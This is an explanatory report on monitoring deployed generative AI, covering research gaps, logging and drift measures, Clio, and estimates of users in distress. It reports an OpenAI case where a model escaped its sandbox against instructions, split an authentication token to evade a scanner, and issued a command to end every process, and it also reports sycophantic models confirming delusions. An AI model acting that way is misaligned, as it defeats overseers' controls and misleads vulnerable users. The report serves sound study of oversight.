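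*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) provides better evidence. It covers 3,555 papers available by July 2025, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. The safety half combined peer-reviewed papers with preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. One of the two authors read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three kinds of remedy for AI risks. Post-deployment monitoring was assigned 50 times and real-world deployment and testing 60 times, compared with 177 times for benchmarks and test environments and 203 times for the science of evaluations.

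Even if all 50 papers on monitoring belonged to the safety half, they would make up less than 3 per cent of it. This count has some advantages over the keyword search because a person assigned the labels and one of them is monitoring. However, it also covers robots and other systems that are not generative AI, so it doesn't replicate the earlier result.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of gaps in AI safety research, found that work on understanding models fell from 55.9 to 32.5 per cent of safety papers between 2020 and 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18 to 60 per cent. Research on red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards grew as companies released chat models. Researchers therefore did respond to deployment, but these figures don't show how many measured what happened afterwards. The early shares are also unreliable if they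 rest on few papers, and the study marks years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable.

No count of this kind seems to cover 2026. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), the original study's peer-reviewed version in the journal IEEE Access, still uses data that end in March 2025, so it misses recent work such as the deployment simulations by Williams and colleagues. No one seems to have published a detailed reply to the study, although Changbai Li of Oregon State University found an error in the first draft, and the team acknowledged it.

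### Why companies might publish so little

Strauss and colleagues attribute the shortage of research on deployed models to commercial pressure and a preoccupation with existential risk. They argue that the companies with the best evidence also have the most to lose from it, because their logs might reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation that plaintiffs could use in court. Competition also discourages publication. Google DeepMind's published output on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and the Financial Times has reported that the company was slowing its research releases to keep its competitive edge.

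The counts by area partly fit this explanation. Companies published nearly as much as universities on accuracy, which makes a product better, and far less on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. But the counts are small, and universities may lead on medicine only because some of them have medical schools.

Universities complicate this view because they have no chatbot sales to protect, yet only 6 per cent of their papers fell into the high-risk areas. Strauss and colleagues answer that academics can't get the data because companies won't share them. That is plausible, but it is probably only part of the explanation. Field studies are slow and expensive and need consenting participants, whereas researchers can produce a benchmark paper in a few weeks. This would discourage both companies and universities from doing field studies, and would help explain why their shares of testing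 papers on models in use were apparently so similar.

The argument about existential risk is based more on history than on measurement. According to Strauss and colleagues, alignment and evaluation research grew out of a philosophy concerned with unlikely catastrophes and dangers in the model itself. They note that OpenAI did study the misuse and social impact of released models in its early work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh support a milder version of the argument, since they found that safety researchers mostly try to anticipate risks from AI capabilities, while ethics researchers have long studied tangible harms.

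But the trends in *Whose Safety?* fit less well with the argument that speculative concerns have crowded out practical ones. Agent foundations, the most theoretical group of topics and one closely tied to long-term worries, shrank from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent of safety papers. However, some of the research on capability control and threat modelling that replaced it may also be about extreme risks.

The AI Disclosures Project illustrates its case with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI later admitted that it had no specific "deployment evaluations" for sycophancy. In context, this seems to have meant the checks that OpenAI runs before deciding to launch, but the project takes it to mean that OpenAI saw no need for monitoring after release. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the update was an honest technical mistake, because OpenAI's culture favours useful answers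 over keeping people hooked. The project replies that competition for market share still rushed the launch. That may be right, but a rushed launch is weak evidence about why companies publish what they do.

Privacy is a more innocent explanation, but it is a better reason for withholding users' conversations than for withholding results, since a company can report how often something happens without releasing any chats. Anthropic has done this with Clio, its tool for summarising conversations, though Strauss and colleagues object that Clio covered only users of Anthropic's app, not business customers.

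Some of the missing research may also exist under other names. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ethics categories, 48 papers concerned changes in how information spreads, 44 the effects of recommender algorithms, and 16 systems for reporting adverse events. A search for "post-deployment monitoring" would probably miss most of these. Using a language model as a judge, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that 95.4 per cent of the papers from the two fields neither engaged much with the other field nor combined its ideas with their own. Naveed and colleagues drew many of their sources from a separate software engineering literature. These papers only partly fill the gap, because many of them concern older kinds of AI, such as recommender systems and facial recognition.

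### A gap in publication, methods or practice

Counts of papers show a gap in published research on monitoring, at least up to the middle of 2025. Monitoring papers were rare in the safety literature, and the leading companies published little on several of the harms that people worry about most. The size of the gap depends on what is counted. Under a strict definition, monitoring studies make up less than 3 per cent of safety papers, while under a looser one that includes any user study, they make up 15 to 35 per cent of testing papers. There is no agreed figure for what the share should be.

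Counting papers can't show whether the methods are good enough, because a small literature might contain excellent ones. Evidence from practitioners is more useful here, and it is mixed. Rao and colleagues trace automated quality checks from ordinary software development, where they were becoming standard practice by 2008, to tools for traditional machine learning. Companies now sell a growing range of products for monitoring generative AI. But the established tools cover only a small part of what advanced systems need, and practitioners repeatedly asked NIST for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. The methods gap is therefore real, but larger for some questions than others. A company can buy software that measures how fast its chatbot responds, but it will find much less help in working out whether the chatbot is making its users lonelier.

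A gap in monitoring practice is much harder to establish from published papers than a gap in research. Strauss and colleagues describe content moderation and monitoring based on telemetry as virtually unresearched but widely deployed. They complain that companies collect exhaustive telemetry, from prompts and error traces to measures of user engagement, and keep it to themselves. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their own safety work confirm that at least some companies look for misuse and misbehaviour in real conversations.

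Outsiders can't tell how thoroughly developers study their models in use, or whether they search for harm as diligently as they track engagement. Even if they do, secrecy prevents anyone else from checking the results, and a hospital choosing a model can't learn from failures the developer has already found at another hospital. A company that studies its users carefully may publish as little as one that barely looks, which is one reason Strauss and colleagues want independent researchers to have access to telemetry.

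## Recording and checking live traffic

Companies seldom publish what they find in their logs, but the basic procedure for checking them is well known because it comes from software operations and machine-learning engineering. A team records what the system did, removes personal data, takes a sample, scores it, adds up the scores, and raises an alert when the totals look wrong. Somebody then investigates and either fixes the system or restores an earlier version. Errors can occur at every step, and people working on later steps often can't detect them.

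The shop with the refund chatbot will serve as the example again, and its numbers are still invented.

### Recording, redacting and sampling

When the customer asks about her broken kettle, the shop's software gives her request an identifier and attaches it to records of her message, the versions of the model and system prompt, the policy document the chatbot retrieved, the reply, and whether a person took over. These records make up the trace. If the document search runs on one company's servers and the model on another's, the two may keep separate logs with no common identifier. The shop can then see that the deadline was wrong, but not whether the chatbot had the wrong document. Rao and colleagues list such fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. The problem is worse with several agents, because messages between them take time and no log can capture the state of all of them at the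 same instant.

Software can find card numbers and email addresses fairly easily because they have a fixed format. It has more trouble with a customer's explanation that she needs the refund because she has just left her husband. Research that Rao and colleagues cite found that detection tools mostly missed the sensitive material in sexually explicit stories people had written with chatbots. Timestamps and details of what someone did can also identify a person after their name is removed. But removing more data makes the trace less useful, since a reviewer who can't see the delivery date can't tell whether the kettle was still within the deadline. It also matters where the redaction happens, because if an outside monitoring company redacts the traces on arrival, the personal data have already left the shop.

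Reading every conversation is expensive, so the shop reads a sample. A small random sample can easily miss a rare failure, just as a small test before release can. The shop could instead pick conversations that look suspicious, such as those with a customer complaint. Staff would find more errors per hour of reading, but they couldn't tell how common errors were and would miss those that nobody complains about. For this reason, Naveed and colleagues recommend checking some unflagged cases along with the flagged ones.

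### Scoring and adding up

The simplest way to score a reply is with a rule. If the current deadline is 30 days, the shop could flag every answer that mentions a different number of days. This rule would miss "you have until the end of next month", and it would wrongly flag a reply explaining that delivery takes five days. A classifier, which learns from labelled examples of good and bad replies, handles varied wording better but may miss kinds of error that the examples didn't include.

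The most flexible option is to have a second language model read the conversation and grade it against written instructions, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. If those instructions contain an outdated returns policy, though, the judge will approve the wrong deadlines and mark the right ones as errors. Even with correct instructions, it will make some mistakes, as rules and classifiers do, so any estimate of how common a failure is has to correct for these errors.

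An average error rate can hide much higher rates for some groups. In the earlier example, 3 per cent of refund answers gave the wrong deadline. If 5 per cent of customers write in French and get a wrong deadline 20 per cent of the time, compared with 2.1 per cent for everyone else, the overall rate is still 3 per cent. The shop would notice the difference only if it calculated the rate for each language. A sample of 500 conversations would contain about 25 in French, which is too few to estimate the error rate reliably, so the shop would also need to sample more of them.

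### Alerts, reviews and repairs

An alert needs a baseline of normal behaviour and a threshold for how far a measure may move from it. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners are unsure how to set either. It is easy to overlook errors that are already present when the baseline is set. If the shop changed its policy in the spring but starts monitoring in the summer, 3 per cent wrong deadlines will look normal, and no alert will go off until the error rate rises further.

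Thresholds that are too strict cause false alarms. A team that checks 40 measures once a day, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, will get almost three false alarms a week, and after a few months people stop looking at the alerts. Naveed and colleagues report that practitioners still complain about false and badly prioritised alerts, and that adding monitors or making them more sensitive often creates more work without improving the response.

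Once an alert goes off, someone has to decide whether it is real and what caused it. One participant in NIST's workshops said it was unclear what the plan was after an anomaly was found. The wrong deadline could be due to an old document, a bad search result, a change to the system prompt, or the model itself. Finding the cause was the most common difficulty in Naveed and colleagues' review, mentioned in 31 of the 94 sources. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills came next, mentioned in 30.

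If a model update caused the problem, the shop can return to the previous version, provided the developer still offers it. If the cause is an outdated document, returning to the previous version won't fix the problem and may bring back faults the update had fixed. Most automatic responses either block the reply with a guardrail or, with older kinds of model, retrain the model on recent data. Neither corrects an outdated document on the shop's server. A careful team will try a repair on a small share of customers first and keep watching the measure that triggered the alert. It will also have to reconsider the baseline, because the repair may also change other behavior.

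### Measuring drift

Because scoring answers is slow and costly, many teams also watch for drift, which they can measure without knowing whether any answer was right. One common measure is the population stability index. Lenders use it to check whether the people now applying for credit still resemble those for whom they built their scoring model. An analyst sorts the cases from a baseline period and a recent period into the same groups. If p is a group's share in the baseline period and q is its share in the recent one, the index is the sum over all groups of

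(p − q) × ln(p/q).

The two factors always have the same sign, so a group adds to the index whether it grows or shrinks, and the changes can't cancel out. Suppose the shop sorts its refund conversations by the customer's reason.

| Reason for the refund | Baseline share (p) | Recent share (q) | (p − q) × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their mind | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Late delivery | 30% | 30% | 0 |
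| Faulty goods | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The index is about 0.06. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the conventional levels, under which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial one. The shop would therefore get no alarm, although the share of faulty goods has grown by half. With 10,000 refund conversations a week, that is 1,000 more customers a week with faulty goods. If that share kept growing and the share of customers who had changed their minds fell by the same amount, faulty goods would have to reach about 33 per cent before the index passed 0.1.

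The same review describes criticism that these levels ignore the number of cases and groups. Under a standard approximation, if nothing has changed, the index behaves like a chi-squared variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where k is the number of groups and n and m are the numbers of cases in the two periods. With three groups and 100 cases in each period, chance alone would produce an index of 0.06 or more about a fifth of the time, and one above 0.1 about 8 per cent of the time. With 10,000 cases in each period, the index would exceed 0.002 less than 1 per cent of the time. An index of 0.06 could therefore easily be noise with 100 cases in each period, but would be clear evidence of a change with 10,000.

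Drift is also harder to measure in text. A lender can group applicants by income, but someone has to decide what types of text request exist and build a classifier to sort them. An update to that classifier can then look like drift. If a type of request did not occur in the baseline period, p is zero and the formula breaks down, so the analyst has to merge groups or substitute a small made-up share for the zero. Naveed and colleagues found that most methods for detecting drift deal with structured data, and they list drift in the meaning of text as an open problem.

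### Why drift is not the same as harm

The shift towards faulty goods can raise or lower the chatbot's error rate, depending on which conversations it handles badly, and the index is 0.06 either way. Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong deadline in 10 per cent of conversations about faulty goods and 1 per cent of the rest. The shift then raises the overall error rate from 2.8 to 3.7 per cent, although the model has not changed. If the chatbot is instead wrong in 10 per cent of conversations with people who changed their minds and 1 per cent of the rest, the same shift lowers the error rate from 5.5 to 4.6 per cent.

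A stable index doesn't show that the answers are still correct, either. When the shop changed its returns policy, customers presumably kept asking the same questions in the same proportions, so the index would have stayed near zero while the right answer changed. Engineers call this concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs. It is the kind of drift that matters most to the shop, but only two of the 94 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review monitored it. That is not surprising, because measuring it requires the correct outputs.

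The true outcome of a prediction often becomes known eventually. A bank that predicts whether a borrower will default finds out within a few years, and can look up the yes or no answer in its own records. But it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

For generated text, there may never be a correct answer to compare against. Staff can check a refund deadline against the policy, but the customer with the kettle could have received dozens of acceptable replies, and two reviewers may disagree about whether a particular one was too curt or left out something she needed to know. Her later actions don't settle the question either, because if she never claims the refund, the chatbot may have misled her or she may have mended the kettle. Rao and colleagues count the lack of good ground truth among the main barriers to checking whether a system still works, and note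 that some measures also require tracking over a long period.

Teams therefore rely on substitutes such as the judge's scores, complaints, or the share of conversations that end with a human. Naveed and colleagues suggest checking these substitutes against expert opinion and later outcomes in a selection of cases, to learn when each is reliable and what it misses. The shop might find that its judge's scores match staff ratings on deadlines but not on tone. It would have to repeat the check periodically, because a new model may make mistakes that were not in the earlier cases.

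### How well the tools work

In a review dated November 2026, Naveed and colleagues also looked for evidence that monitoring works. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 Google results, and found 6,860 separate items. Two of the team screened these independently and kept 60, then added 34 more by following citations. Each source had to describe either monitoring that practitioners had built or used, or how practitioners go about it. Of the final 94 sources, 37 were academic and 57 were grey literature, mostly the websites of monitoring tools.

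The review lists 60 tools, most of them commercial services or open-source software. The sources most often covered speed, errors, cost, drift in inputs and outputs, and safety. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent's sequence of steps, the servers, and the application with its users. No source covered all five, and only eight covered four. This helps explain why the cause of a problem is so hard to find, since the evidence may be in a layer that nobody was recording.

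Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 gave no formal evaluation of it, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine tested it in live use. Support was weakest for generative AI, where 46 of the 50 sources were grey literature and 33 were tool websites. For instance, Sentry, which sells monitoring software, claims that more than 600 engineers at Anthropic use its product and that it helps them resolve incidents 20 to 30 per cent faster. Even if both claims are true, they don't show how many problems the software misses.

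The figure of 45 partly reflects where the team looked, because companies don't usually put evaluations on their product pages. The review also excluded methods that researchers had tested only on benchmarks, so it leaves out some research on how well language models grade text. The review therefore doesn't show that the tools are ineffective, but a hospital or a shop that wants to know how often a product catches real failures will find very little evidence.

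The review also compares the difficulties that sources report with those that existing methods try to address. The table gives a selection.

| Difficulty | Sources reporting it | Sources addressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Choosing between coverage, cost and false alarms | 19 | 9 |
| Missing ground truth | 15 | 8 |
| Linking technical measures to business results | 10 | 3 |
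| No agreed standards | 9 | 2 |
| Telling real drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 |
| Cost of monitoring | 8 | 14 |
| Results that are hard to interpret or act on | 8 | 30 |

A source counts as addressing a difficulty if it deals with any part of it, so the last column overstates how much is solved. The pattern is still plausible, because tool developers have concentrated on problems that software can solve, such as calculating drift efficiently, and have done less about deciding what to measure and who should act on the results.

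### Health care

Hospitals routinely check their staff and equipment. In the United States, they review the work of newly appointed clinicians closely at first and then at intervals. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) compares monitoring medical AI to these reviews and to the regular quality control of imaging equipment. Almost all of the paper's authors work for Google, which makes models of this kind.

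Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues propose that the developer watch for drift and instability, while the organisation that adopts the system checks whether it is safe in everyday clinical work. Both would judge accuracy, safety and usefulness separately. A discharge summary, for example, may contain only true statements and still be dangerous because it omits an allergy. A language model, preferably from a different family than the one that wrote the summaries, can grade them in large numbers, but clinicians have to check that its grades match their own. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also think that waiting for complaints or serious accidents is unlikely to be enough, partly because people change how they use a system as they get used to it.

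Hospitals can check an AI system only partly in the way they check equipment. A technician can scan a test object of known size and see at once whether the image is right. Similarly, once experts had agreed on what each summary must include, a hospital could have its AI system summarise the same 50 sets of notes every week. This would reveal a change in the model, but not a change in the patients or in how doctors write their notes. To detect those changes, experts would have to read new summaries, much as they would review a colleague's work.

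Monitoring also requires data that may be held in different places. A patient who received a poor summary at one hospital may turn up ill at another, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues accept that data split this way could limit monitoring. Their framework is a proposal, and they report no results from using it on a deployed system. Naveed and colleagues summarise an earlier review of monitoring methods for medical AI, which found little empirical evidence and little practical guidance for hospitals. So medicine does not yet seem to have a tested routine for checking generative AI, despite its long tradition of checking people and machines.

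### When the system is an agent

A reviewer can usually score a chatbot's replies one at a time. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and its final answer can be correct even if it did something unacceptable along the way. Each step can also look harmless when the sequence as a whole is not.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to the model, and they noticed behaviour that the company's tests before deployment had missed.

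In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's rules, which said to submit them on GitHub. To do this, it had to get out of its sandbox, which was supposed to block such access. It found a weakness after about an hour, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already seen the method and used it.

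In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

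OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the work continue. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the model had done, then restored limited access.

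Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. It gives no numbers, and a monitor should do well on the incidents that prompted its creation. Some of the misses were also more serious than "low severity" suggests. In one, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on the machine, and the command did no harm only because it timed out. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, which is encouraging, but the period was short and the group of users was small.

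Monitoring whole sequences also changes the earlier steps of the procedure. A team that scores a random tenth of an agent's actions would have only a 1 per cent chance of seeing both halves of the split token, so it has to sample entire sessions. The violation rate also depends on whether the team counts actions or sessions. If each action independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking a rule, about 18 per cent of 200-action sessions will include at least one violation. Reporting only the rate per action would make such an agent look much safer than it is.

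According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the monitoring that OpenAI extended in August adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. It applies to training and testing with tools as well as to use. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token, and automated investigators then review anything suspicious in the context of the whole sequence. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble unless something stopped it sooner. The earlier model took about that long to escape its sandbox.

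## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

A team that wants to know how common a behaviour is needs a count across millions of conversations. People mostly can't read these conversations because there are too many, users put private and business information in them, and some are distressing. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the tool that Anthropic built to address these problems. Claude models read the conversations, and analysts normally see only descriptions of large groups of them.

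Anthropic designed Clio mainly to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for. Counting a predefined behaviour is a different task, and it is much harder when the behaviour is rare.

### How Clio works

Suppose a woman tells Claude that her sister Ana in Porto has not answered her since their father's funeral, and asks what to write to her. Clio first extracts attributes of the conversation, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. Ordinary software can work out some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, such as the user's request, a small Claude model writes a summary of at most two sentences and is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details. The summary of this request might be "the user asked for help writing to a relative after a bereavement".

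Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the lists into k groups, which can number in the thousands, by repeatedly assigning each list to the nearest group centre and recalculating the centres. Anthropic keeps the values of k secret because someone running many accounts could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

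A larger Claude model then names and describes each group. It reads 50 summaries from inside the group and 50 from just outside it, so the description captures what sets the group apart. Its instructions again forbid private information. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The account minimum prevents one person who asks about the same problem every day from filling a group alone. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private details, including details that could identify a small organisation, such as a business with 15 staff.

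Clio arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a broad category, such as writing assistance, and narrow down to a specific one, such as help with a dark comedy. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs only $48.81.

The method can reveal patterns that are invisible in any one conversation. In one case, Clio produced a large group of conversations in which many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the requests broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them.

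### How accurate Clio is

To test how well Clio sorts conversations, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial ones in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio formed its own small groups, then filed them under the 20 subjects. It put 94 per cent of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. With 19,488 conversations on harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, the figure was 84 per cent. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which probably also made the artificial conversations worse.

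In a further check, on real conversations, reviewers judged 96 per cent of 200 summaries accurate. Most of the faulty ones covered long conversations with several topics and left out some of the requests. In a separate check of 5,904 group assignments, on average 3 per cent of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

These are good results for finding out what large numbers of people ask about. They reveal little about rare behaviour, because a typical subject in the main test made up about 5 per cent of the conversations. A behaviour that occurs in 0.07 per cent of conversations is about 70 times rarer, and if a few per cent of conversations were misfiled, the errors could outnumber the real cases. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

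The choice of facet also matters. If the summary records only what the user asked for, Clio will group conversations by request, and an analyst won't see that Claude flattered half of the users who made a given request.

### Privacy against detail

Mathematical guarantees of privacy are hard to apply to free text, so Tamkin and colleagues combined several imperfect filters and measured how much private information remained after each stage. Using a language model as the auditor, they found private information in about 10 per cent of a sample of raw conversations, about 1.5 per cent of the first summaries, and none of the final group descriptions. The auditor had correctly classified 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples.

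However, an auditor that is itself a language model may miss the same details as the models it checks, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages could be correlated. Later work, such as *CLIOPATRA* (2026), studied how to extract private information from such summaries.

The filters also remove information that a safety team would want. Suppose a run covers 100,000 conversations and the smallest permitted group is 50. A behaviour with a prevalence of 0.07 per cent would occur in about 70 conversations. These might be enough to form a group if they all concerned the same topic, but if they were spread over a dozen topics they would be hidden in larger groups about divorce, tax or back pain. A bigger sample would contain more cases, but they might still be scattered.

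Anthropic runs Clio differently depending on who will see the results. When it looks for misuse, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and it can link the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff may see these results. Anthropic has described some findings from these runs, including the accounts that asked for search-engine keywords, but outsiders depend on what it chooses to report.

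### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how often three conditions occurred, as shares of weekly active users and of messages. OpenAI had defined the conditions in advance with clinicians' help. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the user shares into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

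| Condition | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The figures in the last column can't be added together because some people show signs of more than one condition. For suicide, the percentage of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the percentage of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

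The figures are weekly, and converting them to yearly figures requires knowing how long the signs last. The yearly share would be 0.07 per cent if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 3.6 per cent if different people showed them each week and the user base stayed the same.

All three conditions are states of the user, which are separate from how ChatGPT responds. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65 per cent both in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and in those about self-harm and suicide, and by about 80 per cent in those showing emotional reliance. It does not give the rates before or after the update. A fall of 65 per cent could be from 60 per cent of replies to 21 per cent, or from 6 per cent to about 2 per cent, and the first would leave users with about ten times as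 many substandard replies as the second.

The deployment simulations by Williams and colleagues give newer figures for emotional reliance, but those figures measure the model's misbehaviour, so they can't show whether the share of emotionally attached users has changed since October 2025.

OpenAI calls its estimates an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. In a footnote it compares the task to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

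### Why rare behaviour is hard to count

The footnote's point can be made exact. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. If the true prevalence is p, the classifier flags real cases at a rate of p × sensitivity, and wrongly flags others at a rate of (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). The measured rate is the sum of the two. Solving for p gives

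true prevalence = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.07 per cent of a million conversations, and a classifier detects it with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent. These error rates are invented, and would be excellent for a classifier that has to judge someone's state of mind. The classifier finds 630 of the 700 real cases, but it also flags about 999 of the other 999,300 conversations. Only about 39 per cent of the flagged conversations are real cases, and the measured rate is 0.163 per cent, more than double the true rate.

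The formula corrects this only if the team knows the specificity very precisely. Throughout the table, the team assumes a specificity of 99.9 per cent, and the true prevalence is 0.07 per cent.

| Actual specificity | Measured rate | Share of flags that are real | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.113% | 56% | 0.014% |
| 99.90% | 0.163% | 39% | 0.070% |
| 99.85% | 0.213% | 30% | 0.126% |
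| 99.80% | 0.263% | 24% | 0.181% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in the specificity can shrink the estimate to a fifth of the true value or nearly double it. If the actual specificity were 99.97 per cent, the corrected prevalence would be negative. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If the sensitivity were really 80 per cent and the team assumed 90, the estimate would be 0.062 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes.

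Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of labelled data. In 10,000 conversations known to be harmless, a classifier with a specificity of 99.9 per cent would raise about 10 false alarms, and one with 99.85 per cent about 15. Chance alone could produce that difference. With 100,000 conversations, the expected numbers are 100 and 150, which a team could tell apart. But someone would have to confirm that all 100,000 are harmless, and the classifier was meant to make that much reading unnecessary. The conversations must also resemble real traffic, because a classifier that never flags a recipe as delusional may still wrongly flag a novelist's draft.

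Reviewing only the conversations that the classifier flags takes less work. In the example, the classifier flags 1,629 conversations. If reviewers read a random 400 of them and find that 39 per cent are true cases, the team can multiply the measured rate by 0.39 and divide by the sensitivity, without needing the specificity. Sampling error would give a range of roughly 0.06 to 0.08 per cent. The team would still need to estimate the sensitivity by looking for missed cases among the unflagged conversations. The 400 conversations would also include some of the most private ones on the service.

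Even then, the reviewers may not agree. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Diagnosing mania from a few typed messages is unlikely to be easier than judging a reply.

Clio can help find some of a classifier's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation in a sample was, then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged that group. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers had flagged lists of combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful, and had often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. This kind of comparison can show a team which errors to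 fix, but it can't give a classifier's exact specificity because Claude's ratings are also imperfect.

In its post, OpenAI doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of its detectors. It also doesn't say whether it corrected the percentages for errors, or how many flagged messages it takes to count someone as affected. These details matter because false alarms add up over a week. If a person has 30 harmless conversations in a week and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 3 per cent, some 40 times the reported 0.07 per cent of users with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI presumably does something more careful than counting everyone with a single flag, but outsiders can't check. The safest reading is that such users are a small share of the total but a large number of people. The figure is too imprecise to show that there are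 560,000 of them rather than 300,000 or a million.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic's study of disempowerment, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), discloses much more about its method. Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They consider someone disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. Because transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for each of these.

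The researchers rated each kind of potential for distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Reality distortion is severe when Claude confirms a delusion, such as the belief that the government is plotting against the user, or supplies made-up information. Distortion of value judgements is severe when a user systematically leaves moral questions to Claude, and distortion of actions is severe when a user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. The last two definitions depend heavily on what the user does, so they don't measure misbehaviour by the model alone. The researchers also rated four circumstances that might worsen the distortion: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence, and treatment of Claude as an authority.

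A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these on every scale. Clio's method of grouping and summarising was then used to describe what the conversations with high ratings had in common.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

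The average combines topics with very different rates. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of the traffic.

The group summaries give details that the percentages lack. In one group, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' claims that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and treated technical glitches as proof. In another, users asked for word-for-word romantic messages, sent them, and came back for more. Reality distortion mostly came from Claude agreeing with beliefs users already held, and rarely from outright invention.

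### How far to trust the 0.076 per cent

With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is only about 0.004 percentage points either way. Classification errors could be much larger. To check the ratings, a human labeller scored 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 74 per cent of the 350 cases and was within one level in 96 per cent.

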